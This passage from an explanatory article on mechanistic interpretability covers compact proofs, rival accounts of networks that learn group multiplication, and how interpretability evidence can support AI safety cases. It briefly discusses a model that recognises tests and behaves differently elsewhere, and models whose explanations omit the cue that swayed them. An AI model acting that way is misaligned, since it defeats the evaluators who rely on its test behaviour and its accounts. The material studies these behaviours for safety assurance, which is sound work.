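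The theory keeps only the largest pattern, in which the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The models' internal vectors have 32 entries, so there are at most 31 other patterns. Even if all of them were as large as the second-largest, the residual would have 0.9% of the table's norm, and the cosine similarity between theory and table would be 0.99996. The pattern comes from the trained weights, so the theory's match to the table is a fit, not a prediction. Gross also thinks that replacing the table with this one pattern improves the network's performance, so an ordinary ablation would raise no concern.

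The proof depends on how far the residual can favour one number over another. Gross and colleagues measured this in one model, after also removing a few smaller patterns. The score in that model rises by about 6.9 with each step up in size, and the residual can favour one number over another by at most 1.85, about a quarter of a step. Finding that maximum requires multiplying out all the matrices. The shortest proofs have to avoid this, so they need an upper bound that takes less computation.

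| How the tester bounds the residual's effect | Bound | Steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out everything (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Combine the four matrices into two, then bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the residual's largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the four matrices' largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Bound every multiplication in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four matrices' norms | 2,732 | 396 |

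The last bound is useless, because the task has only 64 numbers. The paper's results let us compare the bounds of 5.67 and 97 most directly. Proofs that use the better methods, with as much computation as the 5.67 bound requires, guarantee an average accuracy of 0.675, while proofs that bound each multiplication in turn guarantee 0.316. With an allowance of 14 steps, a proof can generally succeed only if the largest number is more than 14 above every smaller one. Only about 37% of sequences meet this condition, which largely explains the 0.316 figure.

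The paper's table of results also has a row for proofs that use only singular values, with a bound of 0.284. Comparing this with the 0.675 would exaggerate the effect of the residual, because the row seems to leave out a separate improvement called the mean+diff trick. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of the sum of two terms, y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each term separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10, because each minimum uses a different value of y. The mean+diff trick avoids much of this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising.

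Without the trick, the bound from the ordinary sub-cubic proof falls from 0.702 to 0.349. The singular-value row is close to this lower figure, and the two rows also change together when Gross and colleagues vary the sequence length. Their trend line for singular-value proofs gives about 0.56 for a model with a typical ratio of 620. The fair comparison is therefore probably between 0.675 and 0.56, and the drop to 0.316 is the strongest evidence that the residual's bound matters.

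### How errors compound

The bound of 97 is 52 times the true figure because it ignores cancellation. Each entry in the product of two matrices with a shared width of 32 is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have similar sizes and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. A bound based only on the sizes must allow for all 32 terms having the same sign, which overestimates the typical total by a factor of about 5.7.

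The attention scores involve three multiplications in a row, so the overestimate could reach 5.7³, or about 180. In a network of width 4,096, the factor would be 64 per multiplication, or about 10¹⁸ after ten multiplications. Even a tiny residual in each matrix would then make the guarantee useless.

In this small model, the tester can avoid this problem by multiplying out the matrices, which takes little compute. Larger networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, so the tester would have to consider all the ways those steps might behave. Gross agreed with Filan that this becomes equivalent to running the network on every input.

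Gross and colleagues call the problem "compounding structureless noise" and identify it as a key obstacle to compact proofs. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors stay small. Gross gives the example of random high-dimensional vectors, which are almost always nearly perpendicular. Confirming this for a particular set means comparing every pair, and finding a substantially faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

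Whether a residual appears structureless depends partly on what the tester knows. When Gross and colleagues replaced the residual matrices in the closely studied model with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained model's value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so its residual isn't just noise. The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that these errors remained after training because a large maximum tends to have a wider lead over the runner-up, so a little noise there does less harm.

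### Weak proofs and false explanations

A theory that yields a poor bound may still be right, because the proof technique may be weak. In the results above, changing only how the proof bounds the residual lowered the guarantee from 0.675 to 0.316, and omitting the mean+diff trick halved the guarantee for about the same amount of computation, although neither change affected how accurately the theory describes the network.

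Gross and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that difficulties with proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks, and that poor bounds suggest gaps in the explanation. Gross told Filan that whenever a proof about modular addition was hard to shorten, a closer look revealed something that Gross had only thought was understood. In one such network, the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up boxes, one per neuron. The proof required roughly one pass over the weights plus one over the data, but its bound was loose. Nobody could explain why the boxes that were too large nearly offset those that were too small.

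The two sides are partly discussing different explanations. Gross distinguishes explaining how an idealised network finds the answer from explaining why a particular trained network stays close to that ideal. Calculating the ideal network's margin takes very little computation, and nearly all of the work in these proofs goes into bounding the trained network's deviation from it. A poor bound can therefore show that nobody has explained why the trained network stays close to the ideal, without counting against the account of the ideal network.

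On a small network, a tester can tell which problem they have by calculating the true deviation on the inputs the proof failed to cover. The technique was too weak if the margin is larger than the true deviation, and the theory has left out something that matters if the margin is smaller. On a large network, the tester can usually run this check only on a sample of inputs, which can help diagnose the failure but can't restore the guarantee. Without such a check, a low bound is weak evidence against a theory, whereas a high bound from a short proof is strong evidence for the parts of the theory the proof uses. Researchers have also used these bounds to judge rival accounts of networks that multiply elements of a mathematical group.

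### Attempts to extend the method

Writing a new proof by hand for every network and task is slow. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, to construct a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe a model's activations across all its layers, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at a time.

Gross described the plan to Filan in 2025, when the project was a few weeks old. The proof includes a record of which features are active on each piece of text, and uses only the model's last step to calculate the loss those features imply. It must also bound the difference between the crosscoder's description and the model's real computation. Bounding it separately for every piece of text would save no computation, so the proof passes each feature through the model once and combines the errors.

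That shortcut works only if the features don't interact, and they do interact when a nonlinear neuron responds to two of them at once. The proof therefore needs a bound on the interaction between each pair of features, which takes roughly as much compute as running the model *n*² times, where *n* is the number of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* defines the MLP interaction metric, which measures the error that arises when several features act on one neuron. This metric may be more useful than the proof. Gross expected the full bounds to be "almost certainly" vacuous (too low to be informative), but hoped the metric would show where an explanation needs more work.

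*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing neural network verification software to find circuits in vision models. It guarantees that the circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, and that this agreement holds when the activations patched into the network vary continuously, which resembles a pessimal ablation. It also provides guarantees about how small the circuit is. In experiments, the circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those from standard methods. However, the guarantees cover whether a circuit matches its network, not whether the network performs well across a whole distribution.

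Another option is to change the network to make proofs about it easier. In 2025 Gross was advising projects that tried to fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. Fine-tuning can't remove everything a theory treats as noise, because some of it comes from circuits that are important for other inputs. For those cases, Gross suggests rearranging the network so that errors that cancel by chance would cancel systematically.

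Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs if the stakes justify altering the model and spending the resources, but doesn't expect informative proofs for models as companies now deploy them. At most, a proof might involve running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word. ARC, which funded the original work, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal" and presents compact proofs as useful mainly for developing alternatives. ARC's own alternative is the average-case estimation described earlier, which gives up the guarantee to avoid assuming the worst case for every error.

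## When rival explanations pass the same tests

The best-documented dispute is about how small networks learn to combine the elements of a group. In mathematics, a group is a collection of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them into another, such as addition on a clock face. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Three teams have explained how small networks learn S₅. The first two gave incompatible accounts, and each passed the tests its own team had chosen.

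All three teams used networks with one hidden layer. Given elements x and y, each hidden neuron computes ReLU(l(x) + r(y)), multiplies that value by a weight u(z), and adds the result to the logit of each possible answer z. Each neuron is therefore described by three lists of 120 numbers, the values of l, r and u, and an account of the network has to explain the patterns in those lists.

### Matrices or cosets

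*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The sign representation of S₅ uses single numbers, +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd one. The standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. In this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), and its hidden neurons multiply them to get ρ(xy). The last layer then computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is largest when z = xy. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

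Their evidence looked strong except on the multiplication itself. In their main network, these two representations accounted for over 99.9% of the variance in the input embeddings. The two patterns that the theory predicts captured 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and rebuilding the logits from those patterns alone cut the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation of the product from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 that uniform guessing gives. But in the neurons that carried the standard representation, ρ(xy) explained only 11% of the variance, and ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately explained most of the rest.

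Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. The only matrix multiplication they found was in the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They explained the networks with cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides a group into. A typical coset in S₅ contains every rearrangement that moves the object in one particular place to another.

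Suppose a neuron detects whether doing y and then x moves an object from place 5 to place 1. The rearrangement y moves the object from place 5 to place k, and x moves whatever is in place m to place 1, so the object reaches place 1 only if k = m. The neuron's l(x) is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for m = 1 to 5, and its r(y) is the negative of the corresponding value for k, so the two sum to zero exactly when k = m. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and counts against every answer in the coset of rearrangements that move 5 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. There are 25 such cosets, and eliminating the wrong ones leaves one answer.

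Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects. In more than 99% of the neurons, activity clustered by coset. Deleting the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The researchers also altered the networks in ways that should break or preserve the cancellation, and got the results they expected. They argued that the logit patterns Chughtai and colleagues had found would also arise in a network that counts shared cosets.

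### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices only ever shuffle among themselves. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all the neurons share another vector, a. Up to scaling:

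- l(x) = b · ρ(x)a
- r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′
- u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 possible pairs. Changing x or y shuffles the five vectors, which only changes the order in which the network adds the 25 terms. The logit for z therefore depends only on how z differs from the right answer, and the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest is the same on every input.

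Wu and colleagues prove that one of a neuron's lists has this form exactly when it satisfies both earlier descriptions, meaning that it comes from a single representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Neither property implies the other. Their account also explains why networks in the first paper learned the standard representation far more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members for the standard representation, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. For the other representation, the set has ten members and the circuit needs 100 neurons.

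### What the proofs settle

Wu and colleagues then turned the accounts into compact proofs of accuracy. Their idealised network has the same margin on every input, so the proof requires running that network only once. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them and took an average of 0.75 seconds, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to check every input. They could not get an informative bound from either earlier account, and their proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

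That zero shows that the coset account is incomplete, not that it is false. The account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel but not how large their sum should be otherwise, and it omits the bias that the network adds to its logits. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for both in their proof, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The representation account leaves a larger gap, since it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

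The new account is also incomplete. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks don't fit it. In some, the vector a varies between neurons, and these networks have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs are missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the network approximates the full sum as one might approximate an integral. The reported averages imply that these 45 networks have almost no guaranteed accuracy, even though they answer nearly every input correctly. Another ten or so seem to fit the account, but their accuracy bounds are below 95% and average somewhere between 54% and 77%.

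All 100 networks have both properties that the earlier teams reported, so checking for those properties can't distinguish the networks that Wu and colleagues understand from the ones they don't.

### Controls on other networks

The interventions by Stander and colleagues had seemed to be direct evidence that networks use cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so a network has no cosets to use.

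| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, also lowered the loss on both tasks. Stander and colleagues had considered this a strange result that only cosets explained, but Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. ReLU(s) equals half of s plus half of |s|, and in their circuit the halves of s cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to the absolute value doubles the remaining |s| terms, so the network assigns higher probability to answers that were already right.

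Researchers more often use untrained networks as controls, as Sutter and colleagues did for their nonlinear mappings. But exposing the error here required a control network that succeeds by some other method. An untrained network would get about one answer in 120 right before and after every change, so the trained networks would have seemed to pass a test that the control failed.

Random directions are another useful control. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) calculates from the multiplication table of S₅ which 16 of the 120 input dimensions a network should use. It then restricts networks to different sets of dimensions, in both the embeddings and the output weights.

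| Dimensions available | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 predicted dimensions | 100% | 100% |
| 16 random dimensions | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 dimensions from the coset account | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The coset dimensions, completed to 17 | 100% | 100% |

Networks restricted to the predicted dimensions reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted networks. So the coset account identifies part of the right space, and representation theory identifies the rest. The speedup doesn't settle how the neurons combine the information, since matrix multiplication and the circuit found by Wu and colleagues would use the same dimensions. Also, eight of the 20 unrestricted networks learned the task fully with only 33% to 57% of their squared embedding norm in the predicted space.

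### Clock and pizza

Modular addition has produced a similar dispute. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input. Both kinds of model placed the numbers around circles, so their embeddings had the same Fourier structure. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds computed the sum differently.

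The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates and so gives a point on the circle. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. All the pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. With w = 2πk/59 for a circle of frequency k, the two algorithms give answer c these logits:

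- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is small when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre and so do 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

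| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logits' gradients for the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with equal a − b, relative to its overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so it fits the matching gradients in the first row, while multiplying them generally does not. The low figure in the second row means a − b largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The clock formula still explained 75%, which might have seemed like decent support without the pizza formula for comparison.

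Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that the clock and pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied the values entering the ReLU. Assuming each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, they prove that the values for all input pairs form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, if the two waves have equal phases. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's circle can't arise in either case.

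The theorem assumes this form for the neurons, so the case against the clock depends on measurement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one "pizza" network and one "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Both networks had the disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in each. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed almost no difference between the two kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

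Zhong and colleagues' two networks still differ in their gradients and logits, even though they share a disc in one layer. But the disc undermines the proposed explanation for those differences, that one network multiplies where the other averages.

### Explanations at different levels

Perhaps rival explanations can all be true, at different levels of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders from dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. For example, in addition modulo 59, neurons of frequency 15 that respond strongly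 to one number also respond to the numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is about 3.9.

This reply works if the more detailed explanation implies the more general one. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found implies that neurons follow both representations and cosets, so those two descriptions are compatible. The reply doesn't work when two explanations give different answers to the same question, such as whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

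Explanations that agree on every tested input can also disagree on new ones, if the new inputs depend on a step that one explanation omits or gets wrong. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, and all the accounts predict the same answers from the intact network. Their predictions differ when something disturbs the network. On a circle with k = 1, the pizza factor for two numbers 29 apart is 0.027, so the right answer's logit is under 3% of its value for two equal numbers. The clock formula gives the same logit for both pairs. If damage left only that circle working, the pizza account would predict errors mainly on pairs about 29 apart, the clock account would predict no such pattern, and the remainder account wouldn't predict either way. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of difference between two networks when they isolated single circles. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences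 between the input numbers in the constant-attention network, but didn't depend on the difference in the other network.

A language model can't run out of new inputs, so its users may reach a point of disagreement without anyone altering the network.

Some rival explanations can't be sorted into levels. Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks, including one trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent readings as logic gates. A circuit can have many readings because its activations can be mapped to true and false in different ways. For example, a neuron that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs is OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, but AND if only 2 does. They also started from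 algorithms and looked for them in the network, and found that several algorithms aligned with the same network and that one algorithm could align with several parts of it. XOR has only four inputs, so no further input could decide between these explanations. A richer task might rule out more of them, but listing every candidate quickly becomes impossible as networks grow.

### Stating assumptions and falsifiers

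If rival explanations can pass the same test, a researcher needs a reason to think that a pass supports one over the others. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the conditions that would supply this reason identification assumptions. For example, researchers who copy activations between runs assume that the chosen components include every causal route, that copying does not activate a dormant route, and that the measured behaviour captures the property of interest.

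One audit covered ten interpretability papers, including the studies of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and of dormant pathways. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind that claim, and three more partly did so.

The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what is in the main text. They also agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

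Lin and Liu propose a remedy that doesn't depend on those counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the interventions on S₅, one assumption would have been that only a coset circuit responds this way. Writing that down would have suggested trying a network that can't use cosets.

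Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, goes further and fixes the controls and the decision rule before looking at the test data. The study tests whether a language model that explains its answer reuses the information that produced it. Each prompt included a remark that an expert had chosen a wrong option. The remark raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

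Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, then edited the activations along that direction and measured the effect on the explanation. To pass, the edit had to have a clear effect, and control edits had to reproduce less than half of it, allowing for statistical error. The control edits also had to have almost no effect in absolute terms.

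One model, Llama-3.2-3B, shows why the choice of control matters. The direction predicted the named option very accurately (R² of 0.95), and editing along it clearly had more effect than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. With only that control, the result would have counted as a success. But Eftekharizadeh had also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels, and this reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so it isn't a perfect control. The original effect was also tiny, about 0.3% of the effect of changing the remark itself.

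In a smaller Llama model, an effect that looked real on the data used for design choices disappeared on the test data. Another kind of edit to the same model met the rule, but a separate check showed that this edit was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported both findings and did not change the rule. A failure under this standard means only "not established", because the model might use the information by a route that nobody tested.

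A correct advance prediction does not favour one explanation over its rivals if they all predict the same number. Jeong and colleagues calculated how many of 8,640 test pairs a network could get right if its embeddings and output weights kept only the sign representation. All ten networks got exactly the predicted 149. A network restricted this way can distinguish only even from odd rearrangements, so its maximum accuracy is the same whatever algorithm it uses. The match confirms that the restriction removed the information, but it can't support one account of the neurons over another.

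## How close a match a safety case needs

How closely an explanation has to match a network depends on the intended use, and a safety case states that use in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that must withstand challenge and that covers one particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries now use them too.

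### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example whose main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two smaller ones, that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

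It is easy to leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues object that the published version of this example attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. People can make the same mistake with interpretability results. "We found the circuit that refuses dangerous requests" is evidence, but it doesn't support "the model will refuse dangerous requests" until someone explains why nothing else in the network can override the circuit.

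An explanation of the weights can enter a safety case in three roles, which demand very different things of it.

A safety case can use an explanation of part of a network to support its behavioural tests. Suppose a model behaves well in testing, but a critic suspects that it recognises tests and behaves differently elsewhere. If researchers can find the activations that represent that an input looks like a test, they can edit them and check whether the model still behaves well. This requires causal evidence about that one mechanism, with controls as strict as Eftekharizadeh's, but doesn't require explaining the rest of the network. If the explanation is wrong, the safety case no longer answers the critic, but it still has the behavioural results.

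**Extrapolating beyond the tested inputs.** Suppose the inputs differ in 20 yes-or-no features, giving about a million combinations. If an explanation shows that only eight features affect the behaviour, 256 tests cover every combination that matters. But this works only if the other 12 features are irrelevant. If a failure also requires one of those 12, and the tester sets them at random, the 256 tests will miss it half the time. An explanation used this way should already have predicted the network's behaviour on inputs unlike the ones that shaped it, because agreement on familiar data may not hold on new data.

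**Showing that a harmful mechanism is absent.** Researchers can show that a network contains a harmful mechanism by explaining only the part that contains it, but to show that it contains none, they have to make a claim about every part, including those they haven't explained. In the toy network with the first matrix diag(10, 1), the weight of 1 accounted for about 1% of the squared norm but produced the entire output. A researcher who explained the other 99% would have found nothing harmful, but would also have explained nothing that affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues list verifying absence among the field's open problems.

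### What 10,000 clean tests show

Behavioural testing sets the standard that an explanation has to beat. Suppose a tester runs a model on 10,000 inputs, drawn independently from the same distribution as real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

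If a model passes all 10,000 tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails no more than 3 times in 10,000 uses, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

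The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests. It takes about 3 million tests without a failure to lower it to one failure in a million uses, and 3 billion to lower it to one in a billion. A single failure among the 10,000 tests raises the bound to 4.7 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs represent real use and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. If some inputs are up to ten times as common in use as they were in testing, the bound on the failure rate can rise to 3 in 1,000.

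An explanation can help a tester choose better inputs, but concentrating tests on those inputs can weaken the overall bound on the failure rate. Suppose it gives reason to suspect that one kind of request, which makes up one use in 1,000, is risky. A random sample of 10,000 tests would include about ten such requests, and if none failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 26%. If the tester instead uses 5,000 of the 10,000 tests on these requests and sees no failures, that bound drops to 0.06%. But only 5,000 tests then cover everything else, so the overall bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000.

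Targeted tests are still worth running, because they can find failures that random tests would almost certainly miss. But they improve the overall bound only if the tester also trusts the explanation when it implies that the other requests are safer, which is a form of extrapolation.

### Why recovering 99% of the loss does not lower the bound

If the tester adds an explanation that recovers 99% of the loss under causal scrubbing, the upper bound stays at 3 in 10,000, because it depends only on the number of tests and failures. The loss-recovery score is also too coarse to detect failures this rare.

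Suppose the baseline loss is 5 and the network's loss is 3, a gap of 2. An explanation that recovers 99% of the gap leaves an average error of 0.02. Suppose also that the explanation omits a harmful mechanism that is active on one input in 10,000, and that the omission raises the loss by 10 on each of those inputs. This adds 0.001 to the average loss, or 0.05% of the gap, so the explanation could miss the mechanism and still score 99.95%. If the omission lowers the loss instead, the score will be even higher.

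A score of 99% leaves a remainder of 0.02, which could include a mechanism that is active on one input in 500. Such a mechanism would cause 2,000 failures in a million uses, nearly seven times as many as the clean tests allow. On these assumptions, the score would have to reach 99.85% to match the tests' limit on failures, and 99.9995% to limit failures to one in a million.

Even those figures are too generous, because they assume that every omitted failure raises the loss by 10 and that no errors cancel. In the earlier example of the letter z, a hypothesis missed the network's worst fault but still recovered 100%.

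### What a bound on the residual adds

To guarantee a lower failure rate, the tester has to limit how much the unexplained part can change the behaviour in question. Suppose a model takes a harmful action only when a certain internal score rises above zero. According to the theory, the score is −6 or lower on all but one input in a million. If the tester can prove that the unexplained part always adds less than 6, the model can fail only on the remaining inputs. A million uses would then bring at most about one failure on average, instead of 300. But if the unexplained part could add 8, this argument doesn't lower the guaranteed failure rate, even if the theory is right about everything it describes. Compact proofs make the same comparison between a margin and a deviation.

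Nobody can yet prove such a limit for a large language model, so a tester might measure the residual on a sample. If it stays below 6 on all 10,000 sampled inputs, then by the earlier calculation it could still reach 6 on 3 inputs in 10,000. Using the explanation therefore gives the tester no advantage over counting failures directly.

The residual's typical size gives another way to limit failures. Take the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared residual. Whatever the shape of the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that

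share of inputs where the residual reaches the margin ≤ (typical residual / margin)²

This gives one possible answer to how close a match has to be:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Largest typical residual, as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.003% |

Even a typical residual of 10% of the margin guarantees only that failures are no more common than one in 100. Testers should measure the residual in the score that decides the behaviour, not in the weights.

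Chebyshev's inequality gives a high bound on failures because it allows for the worst possible distribution. If the residual followed a bell curve centred on zero, a typical size of 20% of the margin would limit failures to about one in 3.5 million. But the tester would need a reason to trust that the residual still follows the curve at its far edge, where almost no data fall. Gross and colleagues found that even in a tiny network the residual was not just noise.

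The residual also has to be small enough on every input, and a sample may not show whether it is. Suppose the residual is zero except on one input in 100,000, where it is large enough to cause a failure. About 90% of random samples of 10,000 inputs would include none of the failing inputs.

A tester who can't bound the residual could consider deleting it and deploying only the part that the theory describes. The theory would then cover the whole deployed model, so anyone looking for a harmful mechanism could search all of it. But the model would perform worse. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks, for example, failed on some inputs that the originals handled correctly. No one has an explanation of a large language model that is good enough to replace the model.

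### Confidence in the argument itself

A bound derived from an explanation is only useful to the extent that the explanation is right. Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, a weather forecaster's predictions of sun might be right 95% of the time.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to examine a small fragment of the cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. A complete safety case has many more components. If it relies on an explanation, it must also establish that the researchers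 found the right mechanism, that their interventions were valid, and that the bound on the residual is correct.

An explanation can still be useful without full confidence in it, because the behavioural tests still apply if it fails. Suppose the tester is 99% confident in the argument that limits failures to one in a million, and that the tests limit them to 300 in a million if the argument is wrong, ignoring the 5% doubt in that figure. The estimated failure rate is then at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 300, or about 4 in a million uses. With 90% confidence it is about 31. Tightening the argument's bound to one in a billion would only lower these figures to about 3 and 30, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

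Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. If a behavioural argument is 90% likely to be sound and an interpretability argument 80%, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is only 2%. If both also rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, such as that the inputs they studied represent real use, that chance rises to about 7%. An explanation developed on the same prompts as the behavioural tests therefore adds less confidence than an independent one would.

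They also want people outside the developer to look for defeaters, which are facts that undermine part of the argument. The people who build a case want it to succeed, so the challengers should argue against it, as a prosecutor argues against the defense. For an explanation of weights, a challenger could start with the rival theories and control networks that overturned earlier accounts of group multiplication.

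### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Every useful explanation leaves something out, so a safety case can't require one that is literally true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. It means a deliberately inaccurate description whose inaccuracy helps people understand by exposing a structure that the full details would hide. A description used in a safety case needs to be true enough for the decision at hand.

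They distinguish this from a useful assumption, which people accept for the sake of reasoning whether or not it is true. Gross and colleagues' theory of the largest-of-four network is an example of the first kind. It kept only the biggest pattern in the attention scores, which was known to be inaccurate but revealed that larger numbers tend to get more attention. An example of a useful assumption is that test inputs represent real use. This may well be true, and people adopt it so that they can calculate a failure rate.

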